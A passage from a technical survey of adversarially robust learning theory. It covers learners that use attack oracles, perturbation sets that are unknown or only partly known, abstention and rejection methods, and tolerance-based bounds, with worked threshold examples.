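The guarantees hold for any set U, but the number of queries or attacks depends on the Littlestone dimension of the class, which is at least as large as the VC dimension and can be much larger.

### Counting mistakes

The Littlestone dimension, written lit, comes from online learning. In each round, an adversary shows the learner an input, the learner predicts its label, and the adversary reveals the correct label. The adversary can choose any inputs and labels, as long as some classifier in the class agrees with all of them. The Littlestone dimension is the smallest upper bound on the number of mistakes that a learner can guarantee.

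In the class of 1,024 thresholds t = 1, 2, ..., 1,024 on the whole numbers, threshold t returns 1 for inputs of t or more and 0 for smaller ones. A learner that predicts the label most of the remaining thresholds give, and discards those that turn out to be wrong, makes at most 10 mistakes, because each mistake removes at least half of them. An adversary can force 10 mistakes by always asking about the middle of the remaining range and rejecting the prediction. The Littlestone dimension is therefore 10, although the VC dimension is 1.

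By the same halving argument, lit is at most log₂ N for any class of N classifiers. Thresholds on the real line have infinite Littlestone dimension because the adversary can keep halving the range forever. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) uses these thresholds as its example of how far apart the two dimensions can be.

Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm achieves the best possible mistake bound for every class. It splits the remaining classifiers into two groups by the label they give the current input, and predicts the label of the group with the larger Littlestone dimension. If the remaining classifiers have dimension d, the two groups cannot both have dimension d, because the adversary could then force one mistake on this input and d more afterwards, which would make the dimension of the whole at least d + 1. Each mistake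 therefore leaves a group with a smaller dimension.

This mistake bound holds for any sequence of inputs, including perturbations from a set the learner has never seen. It only requires that some classifier in the class labels every input correctly, which the realizable setting guarantees.

### CycleRobust

The simplest learner of Montasser and colleagues, CycleRobust, connects an online learner to a perfect attack oracle:

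1. It starts with the online learner's initial classifier h and an empty list of mistakes.
2. It goes through the training sample in order and sends h, together with the current example (x, y), to the oracle.
3. If the oracle confirms that h is right on every perturbation of x, it keeps h and moves to the next example.
4. If the oracle returns a misclassified perturbation z, it adds (z, y) to the list, updates the online learner on this mistake, and continues with the new h.
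5. At the end of the pass, it returns h if the oracle confirmed every example. Otherwise it starts another pass.

A small example uses the thresholds 1 to 8 and two training inputs, 0 with label 0 and 8 with label 1. The attacker can move 0 as high as 5 and 8 as low as 6, but the learner does not know this. The online learner returns 1 wherever at least half of the remaining thresholds do.

| Query | Remaining thresholds | Threshold used by h | Example sent | Oracle's answer |
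|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 8 | 4 | 0, label 0 | Misclassified perturbation 5 |
| 2 | 6 to 8 | 7 | 8, label 1 | Misclassified perturbation 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 0, label 0 | Confirmed |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 8, label 1 | Confirmed |

The online learner makes at least one mistake in every pass except the last, and at most lit mistakes in total. CycleRobust therefore finishes within lit + 1 passes and makes on the order of m·lit queries for m training examples. The classifier it returns has no robust errors on the training sample, so CycleRobust is a robust empirical risk minimiser that does not need a description of U. But the classifier may come from outside the class.

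The bound on training examples holds because only a few examples affect the final classifier. The online learner must change its classifier only after a mistake, so that at most lit examples cause an update and removing any of the others leaves the final classifier unchanged.

Let k = lit and divide the sample into 2k groups of equal size. The examples that matter lie in at most k groups, so running CycleRobust on those groups alone would return the same classifier. The other half of the sample then works as a test set, and the classifier has no robust errors on it. A classifier with robust error above ε would pass a test on m/2 fresh examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^(m/2). There are at most 4^k ways to choose k groups out of 2k, so the probability that any choice gives a bad classifier that passes is at most 4^k(1 − ε)^(m/2). Requiring this to be at most δ gives a sample of order

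(lit + log(1/δ))/ε.

For the 1,024 thresholds, a robust error of at most 1% with 95% confidence takes about 3,400 examples and at most about 37,000 queries.

This bound, like those based on the VC dimension, is of little use for neural networks. A network with ten million 32-bit parameters belongs to a class of at most 2^(320 million) classifiers, so lit could be as large as 320 million. That is thousands of times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set.

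### Fewer examples and many more queries

The second learner, RLUA ("robust learner against unknown adversaries"), needs a number of examples that depends only on the VC dimension d and the dual VC dimension d\*. It adapts the 2019 boosting learner, which used a description of U in two places, by replacing both uses with queries.

The first use was to find classifiers with no robust errors on small subsets of the training sample. RLUA instead runs CycleRobust on every subset of a fixed size.

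The second was to list the perturbations that the majority vote has to get right. U(x) may be infinite, but the vote depends only on these classifiers' answers, so RLUA needs just one perturbation for each pattern of answers. It builds an artificial classifier that gives the correct label y only at points whose pattern is already on the list. This classifier is wrong on every perturbation with a new pattern, so the oracle has to return one if any remain. When the oracle confirms the artificial classifier, the list for that example is complete.

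RLUA then boosts and shortens the vote as the 2019 learner did. Montasser and colleagues boost the whole procedure a second time to keep the number of queries from growing as a high power of the sample size. The resulting learner needs on the order of d·d\*²/ε examples, ignoring logarithms. For thresholds, this number doesn't grow with the size of the class, while the number for CycleRobust grows with the logarithm of that size.

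The query bound is about 2^(d²·d\*²)·lit. With d = d\* = 10, the exponent is 10,000 before constants and logarithms. The bound still depends on lit because RLUA relies on CycleRobust finishing.

Montasser and colleagues left open whether a polynomial number of queries is enough. The later work on binomial bagging suggests that it is. Bagging needs classifiers that come from a class of limited VC dimension and are correct on every perturbation of their training examples. CycleRobust can produce such classifiers, since RLUA already uses an online learner whose classifiers are majority votes of about d\* members of the original class. The VC dimension of these votes is at most of order d·d\*·log d\*. A bagged version of CycleRobust should therefore need about d·d\*·log d\*/ε examples and a number of queries polynomial in the sample size, d\* and lit.

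In the agnostic setting, the online learner's mistake bound no longer applies, because the class may contain no classifier that is right on every perturbation the oracle returns. Montasser and colleagues instead use a weighted vote over many versions of the Standard Optimal Algorithm, and after each misclassified perturbation they reduce the weight of every version that was wrong on it. The robust error is at most twice the lowest in the class, plus ε, so if the best classifier has a robust error of 10%, the guarantee is 20% plus ε. Ignoring logarithms, the sample size is of order lit/ε² and the number of queries is of order lit²/ε⁴.

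Removing the factor of two requires running CycleRobust on every subset of the training sample to find the largest one that some classifier gets entirely right. A sample of 100 examples has about 10^30 subsets.

### Hiding the set among thresholds

Montasser and colleagues prove that even a cleverer learner can't, in general, avoid the dependence on lit. They do this by hiding one perturbation set among many.

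Suppose that, in the example of the 1,024 thresholds, only two inputs occur, 1 with label 0 and 1,024 with label 1, each half of the time. The attacker can change 1 to any number below t, and 1,024 to any number from t upwards, where t is a hidden number between 2 and 1,024. Threshold t has zero robust error. Any other threshold misclassifies a perturbation of at least one of the two inputs, so its robust error is at least 1/2.

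A learner with an explicit description of U can read off t without any queries. A learner with only an oracle has to query it to find t, even if it already knows the distribution exactly, so more training examples don't help. In the proof, the oracle returns the misclassified perturbation nearest to the original input. Montasser and colleagues show that, on average, at least a quarter of the remaining possible sets are still consistent with the oracle's answer after each query. The learner therefore needs at least log₂(1,023)/2 queries, or about 5.

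In this example the true number is closer to 10. The learner can work out in advance which perturbation the oracle would return, so it learns from the answer only whether the attacker can reach that point. Nine yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 512 of the 1,023 possible sets, so a learner that must always succeed needs 10. CycleRobust, which checks both inputs in each pass, needs at most 22.

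On the real line, the same construction defeats any fixed number of queries, even if the attack oracle is perfect. For a budget of q queries, the adversary picks more than 2^q + 1 points and hides the boundary among them. Yet thresholds on the real line have VC dimension 1, so for every U, a learner that has an explicit description of U can robustly learn the class from only on the order of (1 + log(1/δ))/ε examples.

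The construction leaves no gap between the perturbation sets of the two classes. If all inputs lie between 0 and 1 and a gap of width 0.01 separates the sets, a learner that always places its threshold in the middle of the remaining range can be attacked successfully at most six times, because each successful attack halves the range and the range always contains the gap. So the impossibility result applies to learners that must work for every U, and many particular sets are easy. Montasser and colleagues suggest further work on bounds that take the complexity of U into account.

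Limiting the attacker's precision also gives a finite bound. With 32-bit numbers there are at most 2^32 thresholds, so the Littlestone dimension is at most 32. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) takes this approach for linear classifiers. Its robust error compares the classifier's answer at z with the true label of z instead of the label of x, but the Littlestone dimension is still infinite without the precision limit.

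For classes other than thresholds, the known lower bound is much weaker, only of order log log lit, because a class with a large Littlestone dimension is only guaranteed to contain a much smaller set of thresholds. If lit is a million, log₂ log₂ lit is about 4. The bound still becomes infinite when lit does, so a class is robustly learnable from a perfect oracle, for every U, exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite. But nobody in 2021 knew how many queries a typical class requires.

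### Attackers that miss perturbations

Real attack programs can miss perturbations that fool the classifier, so a pass of CycleRobust in which the attack finds none would not show that the classifier is robust, even on the training sample.

For imperfect attackers, Montasser and colleagues use an old technique, which is to keep the classifier that survives longest. For each new training example, the learner runs the attack program against the current classifier and updates the online learner if the attack succeeds. It stops when a classifier has survived (1/ε)·log(lit/δ) attacks in a row, which is 530 attacks for lit = 10, ε = 1% and δ = 5%. A classifier that the program would defeat more than 1% of the time has at most a 0.5% chance of surviving that long. The online learner produces at most 11 classifiers, so the learner stops after at most about 5,800 examples, with one call to the attack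 program for each.

This approach needs fewer calls than CycleRobust because its guarantee is weaker. The guarantee only limits how often the attack program used in training will succeed against the final classifier on new examples, so a stronger program may succeed every time. For example, a network with catastrophic overfitting can satisfy the guarantee for the one-step attack used in training and still fail against a multi-step attack.

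The attack program also can't change after training. Montasser and colleagues left open whether a similar guarantee could cover attackers that adapt, or a whole family of attacks, such as gradient-based ones. They also had no bound in terms of the VC dimension, because RLUA's method for listing perturbations doesn't work with an imperfect attack program. If the program fails to defeat the artificial classifier, the list may still be missing some patterns.

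The theorem gives a general recipe for turning a new attack into a defence against that attack without redesigning the learner. Adversarial training has the same kind of access, but the theorem does not explain why it works. The theorem requires an online learner with a finite mistake bound, and nobody has such a bound of useful size for a neural network trained by gradient descent.

### Learning from a live attacker

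In the third model, the learner is already in use when the attacks happen. The attacker sees the current classifier, draws a random example (x, y), and submits a perturbation z from U(x). The learner predicts a label for z and then sees the true label y. Montasser and colleagues suggest this model could suit a classifier that runs in the cloud, where the operator can detect attacks afterwards and update it.

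At most lit attacks in total succeed against the Standard Optimal Algorithm, because each successful attack is a mistake in online learning and the mistake bound covers any sequence. The bound therefore holds even if the attacker learns, changes programs or searches U perfectly. The learner needs no training sample, attack program or description of U.

The guarantee is strong in this respect, but the operator gets each piece of information only when an attack succeeds. The bound doesn't limit when the attacks happen. An attacker might succeed nine times in the first week and once more two years later. The operator also has to find the correct label after every successful attack, which may be hard if the attack was meant to go unnoticed.

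Additional training data may not reduce the number of successful attacks. The hidden-set construction applies here too, and on the 1,024 thresholds an attacker can succeed at least about 5 times even if the learner knows the exact distribution of original inputs. Whether extra data helps for other classes is an open question.

Knowing U can greatly reduce the number of mistakes a learner makes in Ashkezari's online model. In that model an adversary also chooses the original inputs, but a learner could ignore U, apply the Standard Optimal Algorithm to the perturbed inputs, and still make at most lit mistakes. Suppose the attacker can move any input anywhere on the line. Then only a classifier that gives every input the same label can be robust. A learner that knows this makes at most one mistake, while one that treats all 1,024 thresholds as possible may make about ten. Ashkezari lists online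 learning with an oracle for an otherwise unknown U as an open problem.

### Combining oracles

A defender may want robustness to several perturbation sets, such as an l_infinity ball, an l_2 ball and small rotations. With a perfect oracle for each set, the defender can build one for their union. The combined oracle passes the classifier and the example to each oracle in turn, and returns any misclassified perturbation that one of them finds. If none of them finds one, the classifier is robust on the union at that example, because every perturbation in the union belongs to at least one of the sets.

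For k sets, each query to the combined oracle takes up to k calls to the individual oracles. The learner and its bounds on examples and queries stay the same because they don't depend on U. In the earlier linear classifier example, the weights (2, 1) withstood the l_2 attacker but not the l_infinity attacker. CycleRobust with the combined oracle couldn't stop at those weights, because the l_infinity oracle would return a misclassified perturbation.

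The realizable bounds require that a single classifier in the class withstand all the sets, and such a classifier may not exist even if each set is easy to withstand separately. Imperfect attackers can be combined in the same way, but the guarantee then holds only against the combined program.

### What the oracle contains, and what it has to accept

The main objection to the perfect oracle is that it still contains U, so the learner gives up hardly any information. To find out whether the attacker can turn x into z, the learner can submit a classifier that returns the correct label everywhere except at z. The oracle returns z if z is in U(x) and otherwise confirms that the classifier is robust at x. The learner can therefore test any point with a single query, but it lacks the fast way to find the points that matter that an explicit description would provide.

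Montasser and colleagues reply that the defence is still modular and the same attack can serve many kinds of classifier. They also argue that a theory should count how much knowledge of U a learner uses, rather than take that knowledge for granted. The lower bound for thresholds supports this argument, since the number of queries measures something the VC dimension does not measure.

Computation is a more serious problem. A perfect oracle is easy to build for linear classifiers and l_p balls, but the task is NP-hard for ReLU networks. At 1,000 seconds per image, a single clean pass over 50,000 training images would take 579 days on one machine, and even that much time per image wasn't enough to verify the teacher network of Melis and colleagues.

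The oracle must also accept whatever classifiers the learner submits. RLUA submits artificial classifiers that compare patterns of answers, which a verifier written for neural networks may be unable to handle. Montasser and colleagues note this, but say that CycleRobust only needs an oracle that accepts members of the class. Whether that is enough depends on the online learner. The Standard Optimal Algorithm is generally improper, as *Optimal Randomized Proper Online Learning* (2026) points out, so CycleRobust may have to submit classifiers from outside the class to achieve its bound.

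An example adapted from *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) shows how much it can help a learner to submit classifiers from outside the class. An input x with label 0 has 1,000 points around it, and the attacker can reach all of them except one, which is hidden from the learner. Each classifier in the class returns 1 at one of these points and 0 everywhere else, and the class has Littlestone dimension 1. A proper learner, which can only submit classifiers from the class, has to guess the hidden point. After each wrong guess the oracle returns the guessed point, so the learner may need 999 failed queries. An improper learner, which can also submit other classifiers, can submit the one that always returns 0, and the oracle confirms it immediately.

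Neither 2026 paper removes this problem for proper learners. *Optimal Randomized Proper Online Learning* proves that a proper learner that chooses its classifiers at random can keep its expected number of mistakes to order lit·log T over T rounds. But an attack program receives the classifier after the random choice, so it can still exploit the classifier's one weak point. Braverman and colleagues show that a proper learner needs only on the order of lit rounds if the errors it sees are less adversarial, for example random. In their version of the example, a random error reveals the hidden point half of the time, but in the attack version the errors never reveal it, because it is the only point the attacker can't reach.

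For some classes, the structure of the problem greatly reduces the number of queries. Gourdeau and colleagues prove a general bound of m·lit queries for their own notion of robustness, but need only m + 2n for conjunctions, rules that require some of n yes-or-no features to have particular values. Their learner for conjunctions starts with every possible requirement and only removes requirements. Once the oracle has confirmed an example, later removals can't undo that, so the learner never has to check the example again.

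They also show that learning can fail when the oracle searches too small a set. Suppose the attacker can change three features, the oracle checks changes to only two, and the only input that occurs has every feature off. One possible rule returns 1 if the first three features are on, and another requires the first four. The two rules agree on everything the oracle can examine but disagree on an input the attacker can reach. The learner therefore cannot determine which rule is correct from any number of queries or training examples.

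## Learning when the set is only partly known or not known at all

A defender who can't write down the perturbation set U often knows something about it, for example that the attacker's changes are small under some norm, but not the exact radius. Lechner, Pathak and Urner (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets*, study learners that know only that the true set belongs to a given family of candidates. If the family has one member, the set is known. If it contains every possible set, no learner can succeed from training examples alone unless it can abstain.

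### Ordered families

Lechner and colleagues compare two candidate sets by their effect on a given class of classifiers. U₁ counts as no larger than U₂ if, whenever some perturbation in U₁(x) changes a classifier's answer at x, some perturbation in U₂(x) does too. This must hold for every input x and every classifier in the class. A family of candidate sets is ordered if, for any two of them, one is no larger than the other in this sense.

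Balls of different radii in the same norm are ordered for every class, because each ball contains the smaller ones. Sets can also be ordered when neither contains the other. For example, for classifiers that ignore colour, a set of pure colour changes is no larger than any other set, because colour changes never alter their answers.

In the realizable setting, some classifier in the class has zero robust error for the true set. The learner can then train for the largest set in the family for which some classifier makes no robust errors on the sample. The true set meets this condition, so the chosen set is at least as large. A classifier that is right on every perturbation in the chosen set is therefore also right on those in the true set.

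For thresholds on a line, this rule puts the boundary as far as possible from both classes. Suppose the largest training input with label 0 is 2.9, the smallest with label 1 is 5.1, and the attacker can move any input by up to a fixed but unknown radius. The threshold 4 makes no robust errors on the sample for any radius below 1.1, and no threshold does so for a radius above 1.1. The learner returns 4 whether the true radius is 0.2 or 1.

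Lechner and colleagues get a guarantee for new examples by using this rule in the 2019 boosting learner in place of the robust empirical risk minimiser. For a class of VC dimension d, the number of examples needed is of order d·2^d·log(1/δ)/ε, where the factor d·2^d is 10,240 when d = 10.

The later work on binomial bagging should reduce this bound to order (d + log(1/δ))/ε, since the rule provides the kind of classifiers that the bagging proof needs. If so, not knowing which member of an ordered family is the true set doesn't increase the number of examples needed in the worst case. The extra computation is also modest, because if a k-bit number specifies the set, the learner can find the largest workable one by binary search with about k calls to a robust minimiser.

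### When no classifier is perfectly robust

The rule fails in the agnostic setting, even with only two candidate sets. Lechner and colleagues give an example with three inputs. The input x₁ has label 1 and occurs a quarter of the time, x₃ has label 0 and occurs the rest of the time, and x₂ never occurs unless the attacker produces it. The attacker can change x₁ to x₂ under both candidate sets, and can also change x₃ to x₂ under the larger one. The class contains two classifiers, which are right on x₁ and x₃ but disagree about x₂.

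| Label given to x₂ | Robust error under the smaller set | Robust error under the larger set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3/4 |
| 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The training sample is the same in both cases, so the learner can't use it to decide which label to choose. Because no classifier is perfect under the larger set, the rule picks the smaller one and labels x₂ as 1. If the larger set is the true one, the robust error is 3/4 when it could have been 1/4.

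A perfect attack oracle solves this problem. In the example, the learner submits the classifier that labels x₂ as 1, together with x₃, and can tell from the oracle's answer which set is true. In general, the learner considers every subset of its m training examples that some classifier gets entirely right under some candidate set. It finds the largest such candidate set for each subset and sorts the subsets by these candidate sets. It then uses the oracle in a binary search to find which subsets are realizable under the true set, and trains on the largest of those subsets as before. There are at most 2^m subsets, so the search takes about m steps with at most m queries each. A sample of 100 examples needs at most about 10,000 queries, but the learner may have to sort 10^30 subsets.

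Neither the number of examples nor the number of queries depends on the Littlestone dimension. A learner with an oracle can therefore learn thresholds on the real line against balls of unknown radius, although no learner can do so against every possible set. The proof of that impossibility places a boundary, unknown to the learner, between two inputs. Moving the boundary enlarges one input's perturbation set and shrinks the other's, so the candidate sets aren't ordered.

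### Two clusters and an unknown boundary

Lechner and colleagues use a similar example to show what happens without an order. The version here swaps their labels to match the thresholds used so far. The only inputs are −3 with label 0 and 3 with label 1, and they are equally likely. The attacker can move inputs at or below zero by less than a, and inputs above zero by less than b.

When a + b = 6, the two perturbation sets meet only at the point a − 3. The threshold a − 3 has zero robust error. Any other threshold lies inside one of the two sets, so the attacker can cause errors on half of the examples.

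| a | b | Reachable from −3 | Reachable from 3 | Only threshold with zero robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | −7 to 1 | 1 to 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | −6 to 0 | 0 to 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | −5 to −1 | −1 to 7 | −1 |

Suppose first that the defender knows one radius is twice the other, but not which one is larger. This gives two ordered families. Training for the largest workable set gives the threshold 1 in one family and −1 in the other. The sample contains only copies of −3 and 3, so the defender can't tell from it which threshold is right, and the wrong one has a robust error of 1/2.

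With a perfect attack oracle and any finite number k of ordered families, the learner can train one classifier for each family and then find which one withstands the true attacker. For example, the balls in the l_1, l_2 and l_infinity norms and in the l_0 distance, which counts the changed values, form four such families. Lechner and colleagues treat the k classifiers as a small class with Littlestone dimension at most log₂ k and apply the earlier results on learning with an oracle. It would be simpler to test each classifier with the oracle on the same fresh examples and keep the one with the fewest failures.

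If the defender knows only that a + b = 6, even the oracle isn't enough. Infinitely many pairs (a, b) satisfy this equation, and a classifier that always returns a label can have zero robust error for at most one of them. To have zero robust error for both (4, 2) and (2, 4), for instance, it would have to label the point 0 as both 0 and 1.

As with the set hidden among thresholds, each of the oracle's answers may give no more information than a yes or a no. Any fixed number of answers can therefore lead the learner to only finitely many classifiers, which together cover only finitely many pairs. Getting close to the right threshold doesn't help either. If the right threshold is 1 and the learner returns 0.999, the attacker can move −3 to 0.9995 and still fool the classifier on half of the examples.

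### Abstaining where two learners disagree

Lechner and colleagues solve the example by letting the classifier abstain. Their measure of error counts an input as wrong if the classifier mislabels it or abstains on it, or if the classifier mislabels any allowed perturbation of it. Abstaining on an altered input does not count as an error. A classifier that always abstains would still have an error of 100%, because it would abstain on every unaltered input.

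The solution uses two learners, each of which assumes that the attacker can move inputs on only one side:

1. The first assumes that b = 0 and trains for the largest possible a, which is 6. Its classifier returns 0 for everything below 3 and 1 from 3 upwards.
2. The second assumes that a = 0 and trains for the largest possible b, also 6. Its classifier returns 0 up to −3 and 1 for everything above. (This is a limit of thresholds rather than a threshold. Lechner and colleagues add such limits to the class, which doesn't change its VC dimension.)
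3. The combined classifier returns a label where the two agree and abstains where they don't.

The combined classifier returns 0 up to −3, returns 1 from 3 upwards, and abstains in between. It labels both original inputs correctly. The attacker can move −3 anywhere below a − 3, where the classifier returns 0 or abstains, and the same argument applies to 3. The error is therefore zero for every pair with a + b = 6, without an oracle.

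But an attacker who moves every input towards the middle can make the classifier abstain every time. If abstaining on an altered input does harm, as it would for a car's camera, this measure of error doesn't count that harm.

The same method works in the realizable setting for k ordered families. The learner trains one classifier per family and returns a label only if all k agree. One of these classifiers was trained for a perturbation set at least as large as the true one, so it is rarely wrong on a perturbed input. The combined classifier either agrees with that classifier or abstains, so the labels it returns are rarely wrong either.

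The remaining task is to limit abstentions on unaltered inputs. Lechner and colleagues add up the disagreements between all pairs of classifiers, which multiplies the number of examples needed by k². A factor of k should be enough. Two classifiers can disagree on an unaltered input only if one of them is wrong, so the k error rates can be added up instead.

### No candidate sets at all

In the two-cluster example, the learner didn't need the candidate sets. The thresholds that fit the training examples are those above −3 and up to 3. They all give the same label to any point up to −3 or from 3 upwards, and disagree in between. A learner that returns a label only where they all agree would end up with the same classifier.

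Lechner and colleagues generalise this to a learner that needs no information about the true set. It considers every classifier in the class that makes no ordinary errors on the training sample, and abstains wherever two of them disagree. In the realizable setting, one of these classifiers, h\*, has zero robust error. Any label the learner returns matches that of h\*, so the probability of drawing an example with an allowed perturbation that the learner mislabels is zero. This holds for every perturbation set for which some classifier in the class has zero robust error.

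How often the learner abstains on unaltered inputs depends on the disagreement coefficient θ. For a given r, we take all classifiers that differ from h\* on at most a share r of the inputs, and find the share of inputs on which at least two of them disagree. θ is the largest possible ratio of this second share to r. For thresholds, θ is at most 2, because a threshold that differs from h\* on a share r of inputs can lie on either side of h\*.

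With enough examples, every classifier that fits the sample has an ordinary error of at most ε/θ, so these classifiers disagree on at most a fraction ε of unaltered inputs. Lechner and colleagues bound the number of examples needed at order (d + log(1/δ))·θ²/ε², where θ is the worst case over all distributions.

That worst case can be infinite even for simple classes. Suppose each classifier labels the points inside some interval 1 and all others 0, inputs are spread evenly over a line, and every training input has label 0. For any new point, a tiny interval around it and an interval elsewhere can both fit the training data, but they give the point different labels. The learner therefore abstains on almost every input, including unaltered ones.

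For neural networks, the learner would also have to find out whether all networks that fit the training data agree on a given input. It could add the input to the training set with each label in turn and check whether some network still fits perfectly, but this takes two exact training runs for every prediction.

### A batch of unlabelled test inputs

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, avoid the need for a finite disagreement coefficient by letting the learner see its test inputs before it decides which ones to label. Their learner is called Rejectron. It first trains an ordinary classifier h on m labelled examples. An attacker who knows h, the training data and the learner's code then replaces any number of m fresh test inputs with anything at all. Rejectron processes the resulting batch as follows:

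1. It looks for a classifier c in the class that agrees with h on every training input but disagrees with it on as many of the remaining test inputs as possible.
2. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the batch, it rejects every input on which c and h disagree, and returns to step 1.
3. Otherwise it stops, and uses h to label everything it hasn't rejected.

The proof assumes that some classifier f in the class gives the true label of every input, including the attacker's. If more than a share ε of the batch were accepted but mislabelled by h, f would qualify as c and Rejectron would continue. When Rejectron stops, such errors therefore make up at most a share ε of the batch.

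Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. Rejectron never rejects a training input, so it is unlikely to reject many new inputs from the same distribution.

With a suitable ε, both the error rate on the batch and the share of the original test inputs that Rejectron would reject are at most

√((2d/m)·log₂(2m)) + (1/m)·log₂(1/δ).

For d = 10, m = 100,000 and 95% confidence, this is about 6%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a rate of order √(d/m) is unavoidable for some classes, even though ordinary learning achieves d/m. The learner also needs about as many test inputs as training examples.

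Rejectron can reject most of the batch, but the share it rejects is at most the share that the attacker altered plus the bound above. If the attacker alters 30% of the inputs in this example, Rejectron rejects at most 36%.

Rejectron does much better on the intervals where the previous learner failed. Suppose h returns 0 everywhere. Rejectron rejects a gap between training inputs only if more than a fraction ε of the batch falls into it. An attacker can get a few wrong labels by placing inputs in a gap, but Rejectron rejects a large cluster of such inputs.

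The batch is necessary because an attacker who finds one input that h mislabels can send it thousands of times. A learner that decided in advance to label that input will be wrong every time.

Goldwasser and colleagues also define error differently. If an attacker replaces a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, the correct answer under their definition is "dog", while under robust error it is still "cat". This lets them allow arbitrary changes. Lechner and colleagues' learner needs no candidate sets, but it has no guarantee if the attacker can turn any input into any other, because no useful classifier would then have zero robust error.

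The experiments are weaker evidence for the method than the theorem is. Goldwasser and colleagues trained classifiers on 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters. In one test batch, half of the images were near-copies of one misclassified image per letter, with a single pixel slightly changed. In another, half were capital letters. They used a simplified, single-round unsupervised version of their method. A second model learned to tell training images from test images, and they rejected the images it clearly identified as test images. With a suitable cutoff, this gave few errors and few rejections of ordinary letters. SelectiveNet, an earlier method that doesn't use the test batch, had an error rate of 0.8% on the batch with capitals but 77% on the one with near-copies. However, 3,000 near-copies of the same image are easy to spot, and the simplified version doesn't have the full algorithm's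 guarantee.

The guarantee also weakens quickly if no classifier in the class is perfect. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if the best classifier has an error rate of η on both the training and the test distribution, no learner can guarantee that its error rate and rejection rate are both below √(η/8). If η is 1%, this limit is about 3.5%.

### A finite list of candidates

A learner that finds out after each prediction what the attacker did, as in Ashkezari's online model, doesn't need to abstain. Suppose the learner has N candidate sets, which don't have to be ordered. It runs one copy of the known-set algorithm for each candidate and predicts the label that most copies give. It removes every copy that makes a mistake, and when none are left it brings them all back.

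Each mistake of the majority removes at least half of the remaining copies. The copy with the true set makes at most L mistakes, where L is the adapted Littlestone dimension for that set, so the learner restarts at most L times. Ashkezari's bound is (L + 1)·log₂ N mistakes, where N is the number of candidate sets. This seems slightly too low, because it leaves out the mistake that removes the last copies before each restart. With 16 candidates and L = 5, the formula gives 24, while including those mistakes gives 29. Either way, the bound grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates.

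The bound depends only on L for the true set, so it can be finite even if other candidates on the list are impossible to learn. A second, randomised learner has an expected number of mistakes close to the largest L on the list, plus smaller terms. This is better when all the candidates are about equally hard to learn. Ashkezari leaves open the case of infinite families with some structure, such as an order.

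### Tolerance for an approximate radius

Sometimes the defender knows the shape of the set but only roughly its size. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, argue that it makes little sense to seek the lowest possible error at a somewhat arbitrary radius r. They therefore compare the learner's robust error at r with the best classifier's robust error at the larger radius (1 + γ)r.

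This makes a simple method work. The learner replaces each training input with a random point within (1 + γ)r of it, trains an ordinary classifier on these points, and classifies a test input by a majority vote over the ball of radius γr around it. The method resembles randomized smoothing, but the theorem bounds the number of training examples needed for low robust error, which a certificate for a single input doesn't do.

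Without tolerance, the method can fail for the same reason learning fails in the two-cluster example. If the inputs are −1 and 1 and the attacker can move each by less than 1, only the threshold 0 is robust, and a threshold learned from random training points will almost never be exactly 0. With tolerance, there is a gap between the two sets, and any threshold well inside it works.

For inputs with n values, this method needs about (1 + 1/γ)^n times as many examples as ordinary learning, or about 26 billion times as many when γ = 0.1 and n = 10. Ashtiani and colleagues also give a more complicated learner, based on boosting, that reduces this factor to one of order n·log(1 + 1/γ), ignoring other logarithmic factors. In the same example, that is about 24.

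Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, get a similar bound with a single robust empirical risk minimiser. In the realizable setting, they train it for the radius (1 + γ)r and then take the same majority vote. If the vote is wrong at some point within r of x, the minimiser mislabels at least half of the small ball around that point. This region fills a noticeable share of the larger ball around x, so a finite set of points spread through that ball will include one of the errors. The minimiser therefore only has to generalise over finitely many perturbations of each input, which is much easier than over infinitely many.

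The bagging results of 2026 require no tolerance, so the main advantage of this learner is that it trains one classifier instead of many. But it needs a radius at test time, because it makes each prediction by a vote over a ball of radius γr.

Tolerance allows for a small error in the radius, but it doesn't help a learner that doesn't know the set's shape. In the two-cluster example with γ = 0.1, a + b can be at most about 5.45. If a = 4 and b ≈ 1.45, the threshold must lie between 1 and 1.55. If the two radii are swapped, it must lie between −1.55 and −1. These ranges don't overlap, so a learner that sees only the sample still has to guess which one to use.

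A similar relaxation helps against a live attacker. *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (Montasser, Shetty and Zhivotovskiy, 2025) compares an online learner's mistakes with those the best classifier would make if each of its inputs could be moved by a further distance γ. The learner needs to know γ but not the attacker's perturbation set. It can round each input to one of finitely many points, so only finitely many patterns of labels matter.

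For thresholds between 0 and 1 with γ = 0.005, 100 points are enough. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner's expected number of mistakes exceeds the benchmark by at most about 240. No such bound holds without the relaxation, because these thresholds have infinite Littlestone dimension.

### How the assumptions compare

| Learner | What it knows about the true set | What else it needs | What it may reject |
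|---|---|---|---|
| Lechner and colleagues, largest workable set | It belongs to one ordered family | Realizable setting | Nothing |
| Lechner and colleagues, with an oracle | It belongs to one of k ordered families | Perfect attack oracle | Nothing |
| Lechner and colleagues, agreement of k classifiers | It belongs to one of k ordered families | Realizable setting | Any altered input, few others |
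| Lechner and colleagues, agreement of all classifiers that fit | Nothing | Realizable setting, finite disagreement coefficient | Any altered input, few others |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Nothing | A class that contains the true labelling, a batch of test inputs | Any altered input, few others |
| Ashkezari | It is on a finite list | Realizable setting, the original input and label after each round | Nothing |
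| Ashtiani and colleagues | Its shape and approximate radius | Comparison with a larger radius | Nothing |

The realizable setting assumes that some classifier in the learner's class can withstand the true perturbation set. A defender can't check this assumption without knowing the set, and it may not hold for the networks in use, since even the leading CIFAR-10 network is far from perfectly robust to a single known ball. A perfectly robust classifier may still exist for these images, since people can label most of them despite the perturbations. But the theorems require that classifier to be in the learner's class, and the class must also be simple enough for the bounds to be useful.

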